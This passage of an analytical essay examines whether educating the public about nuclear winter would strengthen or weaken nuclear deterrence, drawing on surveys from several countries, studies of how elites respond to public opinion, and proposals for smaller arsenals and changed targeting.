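In real life, a warning about nuclear winter would meet opposition. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, tested how persuasive messages against nuclear use are when people also hear the other side. They argue that a message works best if it is new to the audience, concerns something they care about and remains persuasive after a rebuttal. Most of their messages had modest effects that counterarguments largely cancelled. The exception was a warning that American nuclear use would set a precedent and make adversaries more likely to use nuclear weapons in future. Valentino explains in *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, that this warning still reduced support after people had heard the opposing case.

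Sagan and Valentino tested messages about legality, military effectiveness and precedent, but none about the climate. A message about nuclear winter would probably be novel to most people, since few claim to know much about it. Its relevance is less certain, because it depends on a limited exchange growing into a large one. After seeing the infographics, Ingram's informed group read one rebuttal, from the fictional expert who wants a proportional nuclear response. They were also told that the scale of nuclear winter was controversial, but not that a weapons laboratory had modelled the smallest scenario and found no nuclear winter, which is the rebuttal a government would be likely to use.

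No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of learning about nuclear winter. Such an experiment would need at least three groups answering identical questions: one given no information, one told only about the direct deaths, and one told about both the direct deaths and the famine. The difference between the last two groups would be the effect of learning about nuclear winter. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) mapped 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024 in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, and called for research into what people know about the environmental effects. Only four of the studies they found were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. Preregistration would show whether a comparison such as Ingram's between governing-party voters and everyone else was planned.

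### The environment as a reason for opposition

Environmental concerns are more prominent when people are asked directly why they oppose nuclear weapons, at least in the United States. In 2024, the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst asked Americans for the most important reasons never to use them. Both the general population and people with military training most often cited environmental catastrophe and indiscriminate harm to civilians. The general public was more concerned about mass starvation than the military sample was. YouGov surveyed 750 people from each population and asked most of the questions in a follow-up, to which 571 and 632 people responded, according to the Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality*.

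Italians ranked the environment much lower. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, surveyed 802 people in January 2025, and 81% said using nuclear weapons was always wrong. Of these, 51% gave harm to civilians as their reason, 15% possible retaliation, 12% immorality and only 8% harm to the environment. The Italian percentages add up to 100, so each person counted towards one reason. Many people may object on environmental grounds without that being their main reason, and a famine caused by a nuclear winter could also fall under harm to civilians.

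The 81% also looks hard to reconcile with the majorities who approve of nuclear strikes in the Iran experiments. Battistelli and Farruggia argue that a standard survey records opinions, which are considered and fairly abstract, while an experiment with a realistic news story records attitudes, which are more emotional and closer to how people feel in a crisis. On this view, someone can sincerely believe that nuclear weapons are always wrong and still want to use one when soldiers are dying.

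In Ingram's survey, the infographics address considered opinion, but the news story that follows appeals to anger and fear, so the information may have had less effect by the time people answered. But Battistelli and Farruggia probably underrate the wording of the questions, which they treat as a secondary cause. YouGov's British polls used no news stories, yet support for nuclear retaliation was about twice as high when the question offered no list of alternatives.

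## What would a better-informed public mean for deterrence?

Ingram concluded from his survey that every nuclear-armed state urgently needs to educate its public about nuclear winter. Specialists in nuclear risk doubt that leaders could keep a nuclear war small, so he assumed that any nuclear detonation would carry a high risk of a war large enough to cause a nuclear winter. Famine would then kill many times more people than the explosions. Leaders who did not know this would be unaware of the largest consequence of using nuclear weapons, and he thought their ignorance could make deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening a response that the attacker would find unacceptable) less predictable and less stable. He expected informed publics and politicians to be less willing to use nuclear weapons first or to retaliate if deterrence failed.

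Some of these steps are weaker than others. Doubts about controlling escalation are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't show that the risk is high. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so there are no past cases to judge from.

Ingram also did not explain why ignorance would make deterrence less predictable. He may have meant that a government that underestimates the harm a nuclear war would cause could take risks its opponent does not expect, or make a threat and then abandon it when advisers warn of famine during a crisis. But ignorance could also make a government more predictable, because it would have one less reason to hesitate before carrying out its threats.

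The survey tested only the claim that informed people are less willing to retaliate, and the difference it found was about three points. Ingram acknowledged he had asked about reactions after the first use of nuclear weapons, not about how to prevent it. He didn't ask whether people would support their own government using nuclear weapons first, and he didn't study how leaders behave.

### Could fear of nuclear winter invite an attack?

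If informed people are less willing to retaliate, education could undermine the stability that Ingram hoped it would bring. Deterrence works only if a potential attacker expects a response. If Russian leaders thought that Western governments would be reluctant to retaliate with nuclear weapons, they might see less danger in using their own.

Scouras, Ice and Proper apply this reasoning to governments in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (2023). They work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its research for the US military. Adversaries who knew that the United States took nuclear winter seriously would have more reason to doubt its threats. An adversary that worried less about nuclear winter could also take greater risks in a crisis, expecting the Americans to back down. Each side would therefore prefer that only the other feared nuclear winter.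 The disadvantage of fearing it comes from what each side believes about the other, so it could exist even if the climate models were wrong.

It disappears if both sides are equally afraid and know it. In that case, Scouras and colleagues expect the risk of all-out nuclear war to fall. But they say both sides might also become more confident that a small nuclear war would stay small, and so less afraid of starting one.

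Scouras and colleagues give an example from the 1980s of one side exploiting the other's fear. Soviet officials publicly accepted nuclear winter at once and criticised Western sceptics, but the researchers found no record that these officials changed Soviet nuclear policy, stockpiles or strategy. They think the Soviet government used nuclear winter as propaganda to weaken Western support for nuclear weapons, including the missiles the United States planned to deploy in Europe.

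Ingram gives a different history, claiming strong evidence that nuclear winter influenced Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev when they discussed disarmament in 1985 and 1986. Gorbachev said in 2000 that it had been "a great stimulus", but Scouras and colleagues found little evidence of this from the time. Soviet leaders could have used the idea as propaganda and also come to believe it, but a recollection fourteen years later is weak support for Ingram's version.

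The objection is sound in principle, but Ingram's results don't show that Western deterrence is at risk. Many people who oppose nuclear retaliation on behalf of Ukraine may still want NATO to keep its promise to defend its members. In a 2021 survey of 2,093 British people, 51% wanted NATO to retaliate with nuclear weapons if Russia used them against a member, according to Salisbury CND (2021), a local group of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. British Pugwash's *UK public opinion on ‘First Use’ of nuclear weapons* (2021) reports that 70% in the same survey wanted NATO not to use nuclear weapons if Russia only invaded. Ingram's survey can't show whether his infographics would reduce the 51% support for retaliation.

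Retaliation also does not have to be nuclear. Scouras and colleagues think that diplomatic, economic and conventional military measures together might be an adequate response to the smallest nuclear attacks. Ingram's respondents preferred responses of this kind, and a government could threaten them without doubting public support.

Despite the disadvantage they describe, Scouras and colleagues want the United States to revise its strategy. As far as they can tell, no nuclear state has changed its war plans because of nuclear winter. They all rely on deterrence never failing, and Russia's threats over Ukraine are a reminder that it might. Scouras and colleagues recommend a research programme to resolve the scientific uncertainties, and work on how to limit the worst effects while keeping an effective deterrent.

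Ingram's call for education in every nuclear-armed state partly answers their objection, because a fear shared by all sides gives none an advantage. But he did not explain how to reach the public in Russia, China or North Korea. A programme that succeeded only in democracies could produce the imbalance that Scouras and colleagues describe. Even among open societies, a message that works in one country may fail in another. According to CISAC, Sagan and Valentino's experiments on arguments against nuclear use do not show how well those arguments would work outside the United States.

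### Opinion in Russia

Most Russians oppose using nuclear weapons, which makes the imbalance less worrying. *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2024) reports a June 2024 survey of a representative sample of 1,600 people, conducted with the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation. In the survey's scenarios, the Russian army faced defeat and the government was considering a nuclear strike to prevent it. Only 29% agreed with striking a NATO base in Poland to avoid losing a war in the Baltics, compared with 28% in 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Support was about the same for striking a military target in Ukraine to avoid losing Crimea, but rose to 36% for a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea.

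Because NATO has no obligation to defend Ukraine, Smetana and Onderco inferred that Russians were not merely afraid of retaliation by the alliance. The inference is shaky, since Western governments had warned of a forceful response to nuclear use in Ukraine. Their later journal article gives more weight to fear of NATO. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, they concluded that Russians had become more used to the idea of nuclear use since the invasion but also more worried about NATO's retaliation, and that these two changes may have cancelled each other out.

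This supports part of the objection to Ingram. If Russians oppose nuclear use partly because they expect NATO to respond, their opposition might weaken without that expectation. But the response they fear could be conventional, and most of Ingram's respondents who rejected a nuclear strike may well have supported other action.

Russian opinion may also be less stable than the two experiments suggest. In Levada's regular polls, the share who thought nuclear use in the war against Ukraine would be justified peaked at 39% in November 2024 and fell to 24% by June 2025. By June 2026 it was 29%, while 60% said nuclear use could not be justified, according to Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026). These figures don't show what Russians know about nuclear winter, or whether learning about it would change their minds.

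The Kremlin might ignore public opinion in any case, although Smetana and Onderco argue that it does pay attention. It commissions frequent polls, and Putin probably delayed mobilising soldiers in 2022 because he feared a backlash. But the government also shapes opinion through television, where most Russians get their news. It could dismiss warnings about nuclear winter as Western propaganda, or broadcast them while privately disregarding them, as Scouras and colleagues suspect Soviet officials did.

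### Does public opinion reach decision-makers?

Schwartz (2024) notes that scholars disagree about how far public opinion restrains leaders from using nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) surveyed British parliamentarians and American and British government employees in policy roles, who are closer to the decision than the general public. They presented three crises and varied how much of the public supported a nuclear strike. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* gives the results for each group.

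| Crisis | Decision or judgement | Effect of high public support |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian chemical attack | Whether to use nuclear weapons first | Participants were more willing to endorse a strike and more likely to expect their country to carry one out |
| North Korean nuclear strike | Whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons | British officials were influenced; there was no statistically significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians |
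| Conflict between India and Pakistan | Whether India's nuclear threats are credible | All groups found the threats more credible |

Ingram's scenario most resembles the North Korean one, since both concern retaliation after another country has used nuclear weapons. Public opinion had the least influence in the North Korean scenario, so even if education made the public less willing to retaliate, officials might not act on it. Public opinion could matter more when officials decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which Ingram did not ask about.

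Lauren Sukin drew a similar lesson in Oxford DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making*, saying that public education might help restrain escalation, but that the public could not constrain leaders once someone had broken the taboo on nuclear use. The second claim goes further than the results support. Public opinion did influence British officials in the North Korean scenario, and the lack of a significant effect in the other groups does not prove that it had no effect on them.

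The result for India and Pakistan gives some support to the worry about deterrence. If public backing makes a nuclear threat more credible, visible public opposition probably makes it less so. But the participants were Britons and Americans judging India. Russian leaders might pay less attention to Western polls, or assume that a president would ignore them.

Public opinion can also push leaders towards using nuclear weapons, as it did in the Iranian scenario. Greater public influence would therefore reduce the danger only if the public favoured restraint. In *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*, Herzog (2026) discussed what the findings meant for nuclear restraint in an exchange with an anti-nuclear campaigner, and urged scholars to separate analysis from advocacy. Ingram's report mixes the two, moving from a modest experimental result to an urgent call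 for public education.

In a real crisis, leaders may have no time to find out what the public thinks. In Ingram's fictional news story, NATO's governing council meets 45 minutes after the Russian detonations. Public opinion would have to influence the decision beforehand, by shaping military plans and leaders' sense of what voters would accept.

### Would famine matter to leaders who already expect catastrophe?

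A president who expects a nuclear war to kill hundreds of millions of people already has an overwhelming reason to avoid one. Some leaders and experts therefore think that nuclear winter adds little to deterrence. Scouras and colleagues call this illogical, because the difference between hundreds of millions of deaths and billions matters greatly. That is hard to dispute as a moral argument, but it does not show that leaders would behave differently. Ordinary Americans barely distinguished between 100,000 and two million deaths in the Iran experiments, and leaders may be just as insensitive to larger numbers. Scouras and colleagues concede that nuclear winter has no effect on deterrence if military planners believe it has none.

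Nuclear winter could matter more to a leader who hopes to escape the direct damage. Even if a surprise attack destroyed the enemy's weapons and prevented retaliation, it could send enough soot into the stratosphere to starve the attacker's own people. Knowing this would discourage a first strike as well as retaliation, so greater awareness could both strengthen and weaken deterrence. That awareness would do less to discourage an attack limited to missile silos in open country.

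Ingram emphasised that most of those who starved would live in countries with no part in the conflict. Scouras and colleagues argue that threatening such harm is immoral and illegal, because the harm would be out of all proportion to any military objective. The prospect of famine also gives every country a reason to prevent nuclear wars elsewhere, including between India and Pakistan, although scientists still dispute whether a war of that size would cause famine.

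Uninvolved countries can apply pressure before a president or prime minister decides whether to order a strike, though they have no say in the decision itself. The sanctions in Ingram's survey depended on China and India joining Western governments. Both would have a stronger reason to take part if they expected a war in Europe to threaten their own food supply.

### Smaller arsenals and different targets

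Governments could also reduce the danger by changing their arsenals so that a nuclear war could not cause a nuclear winter. *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum, 2015) proposed a worldwide limit of about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons, which would mean eliminating more than 99% of today's weapons. Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, wanted nuclear states to keep their ability to deter attacks without putting civilisation at risk.

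Baum chose a limit as low as 50 weapons because nobody knows how well societies would cope with a nuclear winter. A permanent collapse of civilisation would harm all future generations as well as people alive today, so he thought even a small chance of it was worth avoiding. He would start with a very low limit and raise it only if research ruled out the worst outcomes. He accepted that 50 weapons would not be perfectly safe, since a war fought with them could set off a new arms race and then a larger war.

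Later research has weakened one reason for setting the limit so low. Baum cited an estimate that a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons would put at least two billion people at risk of starvation. The later Rutgers figure for a war of that size is 255 million. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests Baum's limit may be stricter than necessary.

The larger problem is whether so few weapons could deter anyone. If five to ten countries shared 50 weapons, each would have five to ten. The most common estimates of how many one country needs are between 100 and 500, and the lowest is ten that could survive an enemy attack. By the lowest estimate, the world's nine nuclear-armed states would need at least 90 in total. An enemy could also be tempted to destroy a very small arsenal before it could be used, and Baum thought international inspections might increase this danger.

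He looked for other weapons to fill the gap. He thought the most promising were neutron bombs exploded high above the ground, high-altitude nuclear explosions that would damage electrical equipment, and biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax. An international treaty bans biological weapons, and Scouras and colleagues reject them as largely uncontrollable and possibly even more repugnant than nuclear ones.

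Scouras and colleagues also consider drastic cuts politically unrealistic. In the 1980s, the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested a limit of between 500 and 2,000 warheads worldwide. Even that seems unattainable to them, and they worry that pursuing it could distract from more achievable measures. These include using less powerful weapons, exploding them at heights that start fewer fires, and keeping cities off target lists. Countries could also store food and develop crops that tolerate cold and low light. A government could do some of this alone, but it could not stop an enemy from burning cities, and promises about targets generally cannot be verified.

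If the Rutgers figures are right, the possible benefit is large enough to justify some loss of deterrence. By those estimates, famine after a war among the major powers would kill about fifteen times as many people as the explosions. If a change in targeting prevented the famine but none of the direct deaths, expected deaths would fall unless the change made such a war about sixteen times as likely. But if the soot never reached the stratosphere, there would be no famine to prevent, and any increase in the likelihood of war would raise expected deaths.

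Ingram has since become more worried about the likelihood of war, telling The i Paper in August 2025 that the risk of nuclear conflict was "massively higher than should be tolerable" and had probably risen in the previous couple of months (quoted in Salisbury CND's *The Nuclear War Threat*, 2025). He gave no numerical estimate. A higher risk would make it more urgent to prepare for the failure of deterrence, as Scouras and colleagues recommend, but also make any weakening of deterrence more dangerous. Ingram's warning therefore strengthens the case for limiting the damage from a nuclear war more clearly than it does the case for educating the public.
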